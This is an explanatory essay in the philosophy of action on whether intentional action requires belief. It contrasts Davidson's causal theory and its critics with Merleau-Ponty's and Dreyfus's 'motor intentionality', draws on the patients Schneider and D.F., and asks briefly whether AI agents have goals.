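# One-level and two-level accounts of intentional action, and whether AI agents have goals

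## What do one-level and two-level accounts of intentional action disagree about?

Philosophers of action study the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to the agent. Their central notion is intentional action, something an agent does on purpose, and they disagree about what makes a movement intentional. On a one-level account, even the simplest purposeful movement, such as reaching for a cup, has an aim of its own. On a two-level account, the movement has an aim only because states such as belief come between what the agent senses and what the agent does. The topic is ancient, but Ferrero (2008), in *Action*, dates the contemporary debate to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson.

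A doctor taps a woman just below the kneecap and her lower leg kicks. Later, she reaches for a cup of tea and drinks while thinking about something else. Then a guest arrives in tears, and the woman reaches for the cup again, this time to give the guest some tea and calm her down. Almost everyone agrees that the knee jerk is not an intentional action and that the calming reach is. Most philosophers would also call the first, plain reach intentional, but they disagree about what it has that the knee jerk lacks.

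### Wittgenstein's subtraction

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of raising an arm if we take away the fact that the arm goes up. It seems that something must be left, because an arm can also go up in a spasm, when nobody raises it. An onlooker might not be able to tell the difference.

Descartes, Hobbes and Hume thought that what is left is a cause in the mind, a desire or an act of will. Modern philosophers who share this approach often say it is an intention instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*. Wittgenstein may not have wanted an answer of this kind. A few lines earlier he wrote that a person who raises an arm uses no instrument to do it, and that a wish is no such instrument either. What is left does not seem to be a feeling of movement either, since he describes someone in a laboratory, under an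 electric current and with eyes shut, who reports moving an arm that is in fact still.

Some recent philosophers, among them Anton Ford and Douglas Lavin, object to the subtraction itself. It assumes that raising an arm is the arm's going up plus some further ingredient, and they doubt that action can be divided this way. In the case of the plain reach, a two-level theorist says the further ingredient is belief and related states, while a one-level theorist may deny that the reach is a movement plus an ingredient.

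### Intentional under a description

Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense that calls for a reason. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has given a cause, not a reason. Someone who replies "I did not know I was doing that" has denied that the question applies.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into a house, because he means to kill the people inside. "Moving his arm", "pumping water", "refilling the house's water supply" and "poisoning the people inside" all describe what he is doing, and he is doing it intentionally under each description. If his pumping also frightens a squirrel he has not noticed, "frightening a squirrel" is a true description too, but he is not doing that intentionally. Davidson made the same point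 with a person who flips a switch to turn on the light and unintentionally alerts a burglar. An action is therefore intentional only under a description, and whether a movement was intentional depends on which description we use.

Suppose that the woman, as she reaches for the cup to calm her guest, drags her sleeve through the butter. She intentionally reaches for the cup and calms the guest, but she butters her sleeve by accident. Philosophers disagree about whether this is one action or several. Alvin Goldman counted several, and Anscombe objected that this was like treating the man who wrote *David Copperfield* and the man who wrote *Bleak House* as two different men. That dispute doesn't need to be settled here, since either side can ask what makes the woman's movement intentional under each description. Almost everyone would explain "calming the guest" partly by something she believes,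 for instance that tea helps, but they disagree about whether "reaching for the cup" also needs to be explained by a belief.

### Basic action

The woman calms the guest by giving her tea, and gives her the tea by reaching for the cup. Most philosophers have thought that such a chain must stop somewhere, because otherwise she would always have something else to do before she could begin. It stops at a basic action, which she does without doing something else as a means to it. The usual example is raising an arm.

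An action can also be "basic" in the sense that the agent knows how to do it, but not by doing something simpler. A baseball pitcher moves his hands as a means to pitching, so the pitch is not basic in the means-end sense. But he may be unable to move his hands in just that way except by throwing a ball, in which case the pitch is basic in terms of his know-how. The plain reach is probably similar, since few people could reproduce the exact turn of the wrist and opening of the fingers without a cup to reach for.

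The philosopher Michael Thompson argues that no actions are basic in the means-end sense. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone from one point to another also intentionally pushes it to the halfway point, and to the halfway point of that half, and so on without end. Whatever the agent does, they do it by doing something smaller. The same reasoning applies to stretches of time, so it covers reaching as well as pushing.

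If Thompson is right, both kinds of account need some restating, since both take basic actions as their test case. The two-level theorist has more to explain. It is implausible that the woman has a separate belief about each half of each half of the distance to the cup. The natural reply is that one belief about the whole reach covers all its parts, which are intentional only because they belong to the whole. This seems reasonable, but the theorist would still have to explain how one belief governs the details of a movement the woman never thinks about.

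### Intention, intentionality and goals

Intention and intentionality are often confused in this subject. An intention is the state of being set on doing something, now or later. Intentionality is the property of being about or aimed at something. Many things besides intentions have it, and *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality* (Steiner 2019) gives beliefs and desires as examples. The woman's belief that the cup is on the table has intentionality because it is about the cup, but it does not set her on doing anything. So whether her reach has intentionality is a different question from whether it comes from an intention.

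Steiner then divides intentionality into two properties, which often occur together but which he argues are distinct. A state is directed if it points at something. It has content, on the usual definition, if there are conditions under which it is true or satisfied. The belief that the cup is full has content because it is false if the cup is empty. A sentence about "the Morning Star" and one about "the Evening Star" are both about Venus, but they can differ in content. Some philosophers hold that an emotion can be directed at an object without having any content. A state can also be directed at something that doesn't exist, as when people think about Pegasus.

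A goal also differs from a mere effect. Brozzo, in *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, uses "outcome" for any possible or actual state of affairs that results from a series of movements. Butter on the sleeve and the cup in the hand are both outcomes in this sense, but only the cup in the hand is a goal, an outcome towards which the behaviour is directed.

Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, offered a way to tell them apart. According to Ferrero's survey, Frankfurt held that goal-directed behaviour is guided throughout, and that something is ready to correct it when it goes wrong. The woman's hand follows the cup if the guest nudges it to the left, but her sleeve does not follow the butter if someone moves it. But correction alone is not enough for intentional action, because a pupil also adjusts to the light. Frankfurt's answer was that a local mechanism guides the pupil, whereas the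 agent as a whole guides an action. This answer depends heavily on the notion of "the agent as a whole". It also leaves open whether anything inside the agent has to represent the goal, which one-level and two-level theorists disagree about too.

### The two families

In a two-level account, behaviour is intentional only if belief-like states connect what the agent senses with what it does. The best-known version is Davidson's causal theory, on which a belief and a desire justify an action in the agent's eyes and also cause it. The woman wants some tea and believes she can get it by reaching for the cup, though she need not say this to herself. Similarly, someone who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut believes that barbers cut hair, even though this is too obvious to mention.

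In a one-level account, the basic action itself has the directedness that makes behaviour intentional, with no added layer of belief. Dreyfus (2002) takes this side in *Intelligence without representation*. He draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, whose followers use the term "motor intentionality" for the body's own directedness towards things, and he argues that one can describe and explain learning and skilful action without any representations in mind or brain. On this view, reaching for a cup is directed at the cup in roughly the way a skilled player's movement is directed at the ball.

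Most philosophers who hold one-level or two-level positions do not use those labels, and other classifications group them differently. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) divides philosophers into Mentalists and Teleologists, using the case of Ashwin, who buys lilies for Sarah to cheer her up. Both count Sarah's fondness for lilies among Ashwin's reasons, Mentalists because he acts on the belief that she likes them, and Teleologists because his action would not normally achieve its purpose unless she did. Teleologists can agree that beliefs help to cause actions, so they are not one-level theorists in the sense used here.

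Butterfill concludes that both camps are right, about different actions. Someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running has a purpose, and there are good reasons to run, but the runner may not be aware of any of them as reasons. Other actions happen partly because the agent sees the reasons for them. The plain reach looks like the running. The calming reach could be either kind, depending on whether the woman thinks at all about why tea should help.

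Each kind of account has difficulty with some cases. One-level theorists must say how simply reaching for something differs from a knee jerk, and from simpler processes that track something, such as a sunflower turning with the sun. Two-level theorists have trouble with infants and animals. Butterfill says that infants, dogs and rats all fit their actions to a purpose but show no sign of reflecting on reasons. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so on his view a dog reaching for a bone is not acting intentionally. A two-level theorist can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* explains, that the theory covers one important kind of agency and that there are more basic kinds. This saves the theory, but someone still has to describe the more basic kinds, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks that philosophers who start from human intentional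 action find this difficult.

### Three questions

Part of the disagreement could be about the word "intentional". If a two-level theorist reserves it for behaviour that involves belief, and a one-level theorist applies it to anything with an aim, they may agree about everything the woman does. It helps to divide the dispute into questions about her reach that do not depend on that word.

- **Directedness.** Is the plain reach aimed at the cup in its own right, or does it borrow its aim from her beliefs and desires?
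- **Content.** Does that directedness consist in a state with content, which can be right or wrong, fulfilled or unfulfilled?
- **Belief.** Does she need a belief in order to have an intention and act on it?

Answering one of these questions need not settle the rest. Steiner reports that Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that directedness exists in nature but deny that content does. Other philosophers appeal to motor representations, states of the movement-control system that represent an outcome such as grasping and guide the movement towards it. These have content but are not beliefs. Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, describes them working alongside the agent's intention in a single bodily action, so a philosopher can accept both.

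The belief question is also ambiguous. Davidson required a belief about the means, that reaching will get her the tea. Philosophers such as Kieran Setiya and David Velleman require a belief about the action itself, that she is reaching. Davidson rejected that second requirement, so whether he answers yes or no depends on which belief the question is about.

| Position | Directed in its own right? | Does directedness involve content? | Is belief necessary? |
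|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's causal theory | No, only through belief and desire | Yes, the content of those states | Yes, about the means |
| Motor-representation views | Yes | Yes | Not for guiding the grasp |
| Directedness without content (Dreyfus; Hutto and Myin) | Yes | No | Not for basic action |
| Anscombe | Yes, with no extra feature added | Not put in terms of inner states | Knowledge of what one is doing |

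Anscombe is the hardest to place. She insisted that when we call an action intentional, we are not mentioning any extra feature it has at the time, which puts her near the one-level side. But she also thought that the woman must know what she is doing without having to watch herself do it. This requires more than belief, though Anscombe did not treat this knowledge as something separate that comes before the movement and causes it.

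The same questions arise for AI agents, which are systems that take a series of actions towards a result, often a language model supplied with tools and memory. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like and desires as representations of target states, and so counts many AI systems as agents with both. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), by contrast, uses "belief" and "preference" only as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. Someone who holds a two-level account needs to know whether such states are really beliefs before calling anything these systems do intentional, while someone who holds a one-level account might find an aim in the behaviour even if the system has no beliefs.

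## Why do many philosophers hold that acting intentionally requires belief?

The most influential argument for a belief requirement is in Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes," reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The paper is about how people's reasons explain what they do, and it includes belief because a want explains very little by itself. Suppose again that a woman reaches for a cup because she wants to calm a guest. Her want alone doesn't explain why she reached for a cup and not a blanket. We also need to know that she thought tea would calm the guest.

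### The primary reason

Davidson calls this pair of states a primary reason. The first state is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, his term for anything that inclines a person to act in a certain way, including desires, urges, moral principles, social conventions and passing fancies. A pro attitude need not involve any judgement that the action is a good idea. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, and finally give in to it, without ever thinking it worth doing. The second state is a belief that the action is of that kind, though Davidson also allows that the agent may know, perceive, notice or remember this instead.

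A primary reason justifies an action, but only in a weak sense. A cook who adds sage to a stew wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do it. Her desire and belief correspond to two premises, that improving the taste is desirable and that adding sage will improve it. It follows that adding sage is desirable in at least one respect. It may still be a bad idea overall, just as eating a poisonous sweet is desirable because it is sweet but undesirable because it is poisonous. Davidson doesn't require that the cook go through this reasoning, only that she could have done so given enough time and awareness of her own attitudes.

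He also claimed that the primary reason causes the action, which was the controversial part.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Many philosophers of the time, under Wittgenstein's influence, thought reasons explain actions in a quite different way from causes. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Once we know he is signalling, we understand the raised arm better, because we can fit it into a familiar pattern of roads and rules. Melden thought causes were irrelevant to this kind of understanding.

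Davidson agreed that the new description helps, but he thought it left something out. The driver approaching a turn may know that he ought to signal and how to do it, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. He had a reason to raise his arm, but it was not the reason he raised it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* adds a second reason to the case of the barber. Larry, who goes for a haircut, also wants a cream soda and believes the barber can supply one, but that isn't why he goes. Both pairs of belief and desire make the trip reasonable. On Davidson's view, they differ in that only one of them caused him to go.

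This argument depends on the lack of a better explanation, and Davidson presents it that way. Some of his opponents offer one. They hold that explanations by reasons are teleological, which means they cite an action's goal and not its prior causes. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon propose to identify the real goal by asking what the agent would have done in other circumstances. On their account, Larry's goal was the haircut if he would have gone even without the soda, and would have stayed at home if he had not wanted a haircut.

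This gives the right answer about Larry as described, but not about someone who has another reason he didn't act on. If he would have gone for the soda on a day when his hair was short, he may still have gone for the haircut today. A causal theorist can also ask what makes these claims about other circumstances true. Teleologists answer that the purposive structure of the action does, and that it needs no causal support. This position is coherent, but it takes as basic the difference that Davidson set out to explain.

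Other objections seem weaker. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, whereas wanting to signal is part of what makes the movement signalling. But a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, and the sun is still separate from the burn. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré pointed out that we know of no law connecting a given reason with a given action, since people respond to the same threat in different ways. Davidson replied that we can see that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover each case, but that it might be stated in terms of neurology or physics rather than reasons.

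### Intention as a third state

In 1963 Davidson thought that talk of an agent's intention only redescribed the action in terms of its reasons. He later rejected this view because someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it, which leaves no action to redescribe. The person is still in some state, and Davidson came to identify that state with a judgement that the action is desirable outright, not just in some respect.

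Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, moves further from the original theory and treats intentions as distinct states that can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. People sometimes have to choose between options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe, and they then organise other activities around the choice. Intentions therefore have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Someone who knows there isn't time today both to play basketball and to finish a paper can rationally want to do both, but can't rationally intend to do both. So belief matters to intention even apart from beliefs about means, because a good plan has to be one the agent could carry out if their beliefs are true.

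Bratman argues that someone can do something intentionally without having intended to do that very thing. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and in each he tries to guide a missile into a target. He knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he can't hit both, but each game is so difficult that trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He then hits target 1 through skill, and it seems that he does so intentionally. If this requires an intention to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he was trying equally hard for each. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he could not fulfil together, yet his strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that the player must have intended something, but not necessarily to hit target 1.

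Most causal theorists now put an intention between the primary reason and the movement. In David Velleman's version of this "standard story", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the desire for an end and the belief about a means cause an intention to take that means, and the intention causes the body to move. The woman wants to calm her guest and believes tea will do it, so she intends to give the guest tea, and this intention causes her arm to move. This is the simplest form of two-level account, since the movement gets its aim from states that come before it.

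### The nervous climber

Davidson supplied the most troublesome case for his theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. Both help make loosening his hold reasonable, in the weak sense, and together they cause it, but he never chose to do it and did not do it intentionally.

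So an event can have a primary reason as its cause and still not be an intentional action. Adding an intention does not solve the problem, because the climber might form the intention to let go and be so unnerved by it that his hands open. Davidson considered adding the climber's want to loosen his hold, but saw that he would then have to say how this want made the hands open. For an action to be intentional, its causes have to produce it "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

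The climber has the belief, so he is not a counterexample to the claim that intentional action requires belief, but his case threatens the claim indirectly. If intentional action requires a third thing besides the reason and the causing, we need to know what it is, and it may turn out to be most of what makes an action intentional. A creature that had this third thing but no beliefs might then be acting intentionally.

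Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, points out that the climber also lacks any awareness of letting go as something he is doing. On Hunter's reading, Davidson's early essays require two beliefs. The first is a general belief that actions of this kind will bring about what the agent wants, and it helps to cause the action. The second is about the particular action while it is going on, and it constitutes the agent's awareness of that action. Requiring the second belief would rule out the climber's case, although Hunter admits that he can't fully explain why Davidson never used this requirement.

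The second belief would have to be modest. In a later essay, Davidson describes someone who presses hard while writing to make ten legible carbon copies. The writer doubts that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making the copies intentionally. Perhaps he need only believe that he is writing. Even so, adding awareness doesn't seem to complete the account. Awareness may be a reliable sign that the want caused the hand to move in the right way, but we still don't know what the right way is.

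### Sensitivity to changing conditions

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have proposed, roughly, that an intentional movement is sensitive to the conditions and to the agent's information about what needs doing. A climber who was letting go of a rope on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. If he realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips, he would also undo the latch. The nervous climber's hands would open the same way whatever he found out.

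This gives the right verdict on the climber, and it also gives belief a continuing role in guiding what the hands do. But sensitivity does not seem to be sufficient. *Agency and Alienation* mentions a neuroscientist who intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. Suppose the neuroscientist adjusts the movement to everything the man wants and believes. The movement is then as sensitive as the condition could require, but it is doubtful that the man raised his arm. One could add that the causal chain must not run through another agent, but this looks ad hoc.

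It isn't clear that sensitivity is necessary either, at least if it means sensitivity to beliefs. *Disjunctivism about Intending* discusses Bratman's example of a person who reaches out and grabs a ball that suddenly flies across their field of vision. The catch is spontaneous but intentional. Yet the catcher typically won't look for another way to stop the ball on realising that reaching won't work, and may simply give up at the first hitch. The hand does adjust to the ball's position and speed, but through mechanisms the catcher isn't aware of. If this kind of adjustment is enough, we don't obviously need belief to explain it.

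### Guidance

Frankfurt drew a more radical conclusion in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He complained that causal theorists distinguish an action from a mere happening by what went on earlier, so the two need not differ while they are occurring. According to *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, he thought the difference depends on whether the person is in control of the movements as they occur. This deals with the climber directly, because he has no control over his hands as they open.

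Frankfurt also denied that guiding a movement requires causing it. A driver coasting downhill may be so satisfied with the car's speed and direction that he never intervenes. Gravity alone moves the car, but he is still guiding it because he is ready to intervene. A causal theorist can reply that the driver's beliefs matter here too. He leaves the brake alone because he wants to go at about this speed and believes he is doing so, and he would brake if he stopped believing it.

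Many causal theorists have added guidance to their theory. Kieran Setiya holds that in basic action the desire causes the behaviour and then continues to guide it towards its object. John Searle's "intention in action" likewise lasts as long as the act does. The climber's want doesn't meet this condition, because it sets off the loosening and then has no further control over it. Adding guidance seems the better of the two repairs, because it excludes the climber without requiring the catcher to have a second plan ready. But it is still incomplete, because a want could keep a climber nervous for as long as his hands were slipping without guiding them. We need to know what a guiding state does that a merely persistent one doesn't.

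Guidance gives a movement its aim at the right time, but on Setiya's version the aim still comes from a desire that guides the movement. Directedness is therefore not in the movement itself, as a one-level theorist would like, and the account still has two levels. A one-level account needs guidance without such states, and Frankfurt's example of a spider seems to provide it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action classifies the spider's behaviour as purposeful or goal-directed activity and distinguishes this from intentional action. So Frankfurt's view allows an aim without belief, but a two-level theorist can accept the spider example and still insist that intentional action requires more. Followers of Merleau-Ponty think that much skilled human action also needs only this kind of guidance.

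### Is an action a movement plus a mental state?

Some philosophers, many of them influenced by Anscombe, think the search for the right way was a mistake from the start. They include Lavin and Ford, who objected to Wittgenstein's subtraction, as well as Matthew Boyle and Yair Levy. Levy treats intentional action as a basic notion that we can't break down into parts.

*Disjunctivism about Intending* summarises one argument for this "action first" view, which compares deviant causal chains with a problem about knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs are well supported but true only by luck, so they don't amount to knowledge. Philosophers tried for decades to find the missing condition, and some concluded that knowledge was not belief plus anything. Perhaps the climber example should lead us to a parallel conclusion about action.

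Richard Holton's argument doesn't depend on the climber. If an intentional action were made of a state of mind and a set of surroundings, we should be able to combine the state from one intentional action with the surroundings from another and get a third. But this doesn't always work. Suppose two thieves open different safes by dialling different combinations. If we put the first thief in front of the second safe, it stays shut. A causal theorist can answer that the theory never implied the parts could be mixed freely, because it also requires a causal relation between them.

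*Agency and Alienation* objects instead that the standard story leaves out the agent. A woman may truly be said to have done something because of what she wanted and believed, but theorists turn this into the claim that a belief-desire pair inside her caused a bodily movement, which makes her own role mysterious. On the paper's more modest causal account, someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and in doing so exercises her capacity to raise it at will, so that it rises because she tries. The paper concedes that this is circular, since "raise it at will" already contains the idea of acting. But it does explain what is wrong in the neuroscientist case, where somebody else's intervention pre-empts the man's own capacity.

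Velleman also thought that the standard story left out the agent, and he tried to fix this by adding another mental state, a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that no mental state could play the agent's role, because agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. On his view, an agent is just a human being who acts. According to O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, defenders of the causal theory add that the beliefs and desires in the standard story are the agent's own, so an account of them is already an account of the agent.

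Causal theorists mainly reply that they never meant their theory as a definition. Davidson describes his reduction as ontological. He wanted to show that action involves no mysterious acts of will, only beliefs, desires, bodily movements and causal relations between them. That could be true even if nobody ever works out which causal relations count. The comparison with knowledge also leaves room for a belief requirement. Most philosophers still think that whoever knows something believes it, even though they have given up on defining knowledge as belief plus further conditions. In the same way, intentional action could require belief and still resist analysis. Since Anscombe required knowledge of what one is doing, her followers may largely accept that thought is essential to intentional action and object only to making it a prior cause.

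### What the belief requirement explains, and what it strains to explain

The case for requiring belief is clearest when people make mistakes. Davidson describes a man who boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. He intentionally boards the plane marked "London", but he does not intentionally board a plane to Ontario. The plane's real destination can't explain why he got on, since it was a reason for him to stay off. Nor does it help much to say that his movements were directed at the plane, since they succeeded in getting him aboard. We need his false belief that the plane was going to England to explain both why he boarded it and what went wrong.

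Belief also helps explain how people choose among means. If the woman learned that her guest hated tea, she would still want to calm her guest, but she would stop reaching for the cup and look for another way to do it. O'Brien makes a related point with an imaginary bee. The bee registers nectar nearby, and this directly triggers its flight, so it keeps trying to reach the nectar despite abundant evidence that it can't get past a barrier. To be more flexible, the bee would need to revise its information when it gets new evidence, and it would need something like a desire that the new information could hold in check. O'Brien holds that an intentional agent must have these capacities but need not use them every time, since people sometimes act compulsively too.

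The belief requirement explains less about actions that are not a means to anything. O'Brien mentions someone who scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival. This person acts purposefully but need not have a purpose in mind, and surely doesn't have to believe that it will hurt the rival. Davidson could say that the person wanted to scratch out the eyes and believed that they were doing so. He allows that people sometimes act for no reason beyond wanting to do something. But then the belief does not connect an end with a means, and it explains very little.

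Fast skilled action is even harder to explain. In a 1987 book, Bratman suggested that someone who spontaneously catches a ball may be carrying out a standing policy, such as protecting oneself from flying objects. *Disjunctivism about Intending* objects that a person may catch a flying object for the first time, with no policy to carry out. Bratman also suggested that such a catch might be voluntary and purposive without being intentional, but this category looks invented to save the theory.

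Davidson's list may offer a better solution because it allows the agent to perceive or notice something instead of believing it. Perhaps it is enough that the catcher saw the ball and noticed that it was within reach. But O'Brien's bee also registers the nectar, so it might meet this condition too. Davidson's view that belief requires language would exclude the bee, but a dog also catches balls, apparently in much the same way, and it is hard to see what language adds when the catcher notices the ball in a split second.

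## Can a simple bodily action be directed at an object without any belief?

To explain how people catch flying balls, a two-level theorist has to find a belief, or something like one, that can guide the catch in a split second. A one-level theorist thinks no such belief is needed. The best-known account of this kind comes from Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), which describes something between a reflex and a thought about a movement and calls it "motor intentionality". On this account, a woman who reaches for a cup understands where it is and what shape it has, but this understanding consists in her body's readiness to deal with it. Her arm is ready to extend a certain distance and her fingers to open to a certain width. She doesn't base these movements on any further understanding of the cup.

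Merleau-Ponty explained motor intentionality mostly through examples, and Jackson (2017), in *Maurice Merleau-Ponty's concept of motor intentionality*, points out that the term appears only a few times in the book. One example is a typist. Merleau-Ponty thought that her knowledge was in her hands, and that she could draw on it only by using them. Her skill is neither a set of facts about where each letter is nor a set of reflexes.

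### Grasping and pointing

Kelly (2002), in *Merleau-Ponty on the Body*, argues that grasping an object requires a different understanding of where it is than pointing it out does. On the account of pointing he borrows from the philosopher Gareth Evans, someone who points at a mug has to know which thing it is, out of everything in the universe, and this requires knowing the mug's place in the world at large. Someone who grasps the mug only needs to know where it is in relation to their own body. So one can grasp an object without the knowledge that pointing requires.

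Knowing where the mug is wouldn't be enough for grasping it either. If we replaced the mug with a red rubber ball in the same spot, the hand would have to move quite differently. People shape their grip to the object and may brace their whole body if it looks heavy, so they prepare for the whole object, not just its location. Kelly also imagines that the mug is glued to the table and that he needs a crowbar before he can drink from it. This example seems less helpful, since anyone who fetches a crowbar has presumably formed a belief about the glue.

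Pointing and grasping also differ when the object is missing. After a burglary, the owner of a stolen table can still point to the corner where it stood. But if someone hallucinates a mug and closes a hand where it seems to be, they haven't grasped anything, not even the location. Kelly cites an experiment by Melvyn Goodale and colleagues, who compared real grasps with pretended grasps of a remembered object. People adjusted how wide they opened their hands in both cases, but they shaped their grip differently when nothing was there.

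These arguments show that grasping and pointing draw on different information, but someone who grasps a mug could still have a belief about it, because people can also have beliefs about where things are in relation to themselves, and about whole objects. Kelly needs cases in which someone can act on a feature of an object without having any belief about that feature, and he finds them in two patients with brain damage.

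### Schneider

Johann Schneider was a German soldier who suffered a brain injury in 1915. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb and the neurologist Kurt Goldstein studied him, and Merleau-Ponty relied on their reports. If a mosquito stung Schneider, he quickly moved his hand to the place, but he had great trouble pointing to a part of his body when someone asked him to. He could point to his nose only if he was allowed to take hold of it. Merleau-Ponty asked how a man could know where his nose was for the purpose of holding it but not for the purpose of pointing to it, and concluded that there is more than one way to know where something is.

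Kelly describes Schneider's experience as "a kind of pure motor intentionality". Schneider said that his movements seemed to result from the situation, and that he was hardly aware of any initiative of his own. But Jackson reads Merleau-Ponty as saying that Schneider had lost motor intentionality. On this reading, his grasping was as pathological as his pointing. Jackson thinks that a healthy person can both respond to a situation and set one up, for instance by pretending, and that the injury separated these two abilities. Schneider could still pretend, but only with tricks. He could go through the motions of combing his hair if he also pretended to hold a mirror, and he could salute for fun by swinging his arm until the hand lodged near his forehead.

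Jackson's reading fits Merleau-Ponty's own warning that we can't work out what is normal just by reversing what is wrong with a patient. It also makes Schneider's case weak evidence for Kelly's view, because we can't assume that his grasping was ordinary grasping with the thought removed. Researchers also still disagree about the exact nature of his injury.

### D.F. and the slot

The second patient, D.F., is much better documented. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, report that she nearly died in 1988, aged 34, when a faulty water heater filled her shower with carbon monoxide. She recovered but could no longer recognise objects by their shape, although she still saw colours and textures fairly well.

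David Milner, Goodale and their colleagues showed her an upright disc with a slot set at random to 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. When she described the angle in words or set a second slot to match, her answers had little relation to the real angle. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, she did it without difficulty, and video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it left the starting position. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes a later version in which she held the same plaque for both tasks. She could not turn the plaque to match the slot while keeping her arm still, but she posted it through the slot accurately.

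She showed the same pattern with rectangular blocks that differed in width but had the same surface area. She could not tell the blocks apart, and when she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, she did no better than chance. But when she reached out to pick one up, her hand opened wider for the wider blocks. When the experimenters showed her a block, removed it and asked her two seconds later to show how she would have picked it up, her hand no longer opened to suit its width. Healthy people's hands still do so after 30 seconds.

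Milner and Goodale proposed that the brain processes visual information in two streams. The ventral stream, which runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, produces what we consciously see, and the dorsal stream, which runs to the back of the parietal lobe, controls actions. D.F. had severe damage to the ventral stream. On Kelly's reading, she had a bodily understanding of the slot's orientation without knowing it in the ordinary sense.

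### What D.F. shows

Other researchers have questioned almost every part of this. The least troubling doubt is about how well she performed the actions. Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of 20 new volunteers of her age and found that she posted cards slightly worse than they did. Later scans also showed damage in her dorsal stream. But the gap between her actions and her judgements was still much larger than anyone else's, and Kelly's argument depends on that gap.

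Thomas Schenk suggested that touch was helping D.F. When she picks up a block, she feels how wide it is and may use this to correct her next attempt, but she gets no such help when she only estimates the width. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), he used a mirror to make an object appear where there was none, so her hand closed on nothing, and her grasping was no longer normal. In *DF's Visual Brain in Action*, Whitwell, Milner and colleagues repeated the test with a hidden object behind the mirror that stayed the same size while the object she saw varied. She could no longer learn the visible object's size by touch, yet she matched her grip to it as well as healthy people did. Letting her handle objects after she had estimated their size did not improve her estimates either. Some of these researchers were defending their own theory, but the experiment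 separates the two explanations well and favours theirs. D.F. apparently needs to touch something at the end of the movement, but she doesn't need to learn its size by touch.

A more serious objection to Kelly comes from Schenk (2006). *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* found that D.F. did well when a task depended on where things were in relation to her hand, and badly when it depended on where they were in relation to one another, whether the task called for a judgement or a movement. In an example from *Sharing the World*, she could judge which of two dots on a display was nearer her finger, but not which was nearer a cross. If this is right, she can use her spared information to make judgements as well as to guide her movements.

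*The cost of aiming for the best answers* questions whether the posting task has anything to do with orientation. Two points on a slot's edge fix its angle, so a person can guide a card through the slot by aiming at positions, without estimating the angle. Grasping can work the same way, with finger and thumb each moving to a point on the object. In that case, D.F. has some information about positions that is enough for posting but apparently not for the reports, rather than understanding orientation in one way and failing to understand it in another.

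Even on Kelly's interpretation, D.F. had some beliefs when she acted. She knew that there was a slot in front of her, that she was holding a card, and that the experimenters wanted her to post it. A two-level theorist can say that these beliefs made the posting intentional, and that the turn of her wrist was only a detail of how she did it. But her case does show that a feature of an object can guide an action in detail even when the agent has no usable belief about that feature. So if the posting was aimed at the slot's angle, and not just at the slot, this part of its aim did not come from a belief.

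### Absorbed coping

D.F. lacked a belief that healthy people could have had. Dreyfus claims more broadly that healthy people also act without representing what they are trying to achieve whenever they are absorbed in something they do well. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice the driver goes by the sound of the engine, and an expert slows down on a bend, usually without noticing. An expert tennis player feels her arm going up and the racket being drawn into position. She can sense whether she is getting closer to a good fit with the ball and the court, but according to Dreyfus she could not represent the final position, because she doesn't know what it is.

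Merleau-Ponty used a soap bubble to show how a bodily action can be directed at an object without any belief. The film starts out misshapen and becomes a sphere as each part responds to the forces nearby. Nothing in the film represents a sphere, and the sphere does not help cause the process that forms it.

Dreyfus's main opponent here is the American philosopher John Searle. As Dreyfus reports him, Searle thinks that every action has conditions of satisfaction, the conditions under which it succeeds, and that the agent must have these in mind as a goal. The goal may be unconscious, but the agent must be able to entertain it consciously. Dreyfus accepts, in a minimal sense, that actions have conditions of satisfaction, but denies that the agent has to represent them.

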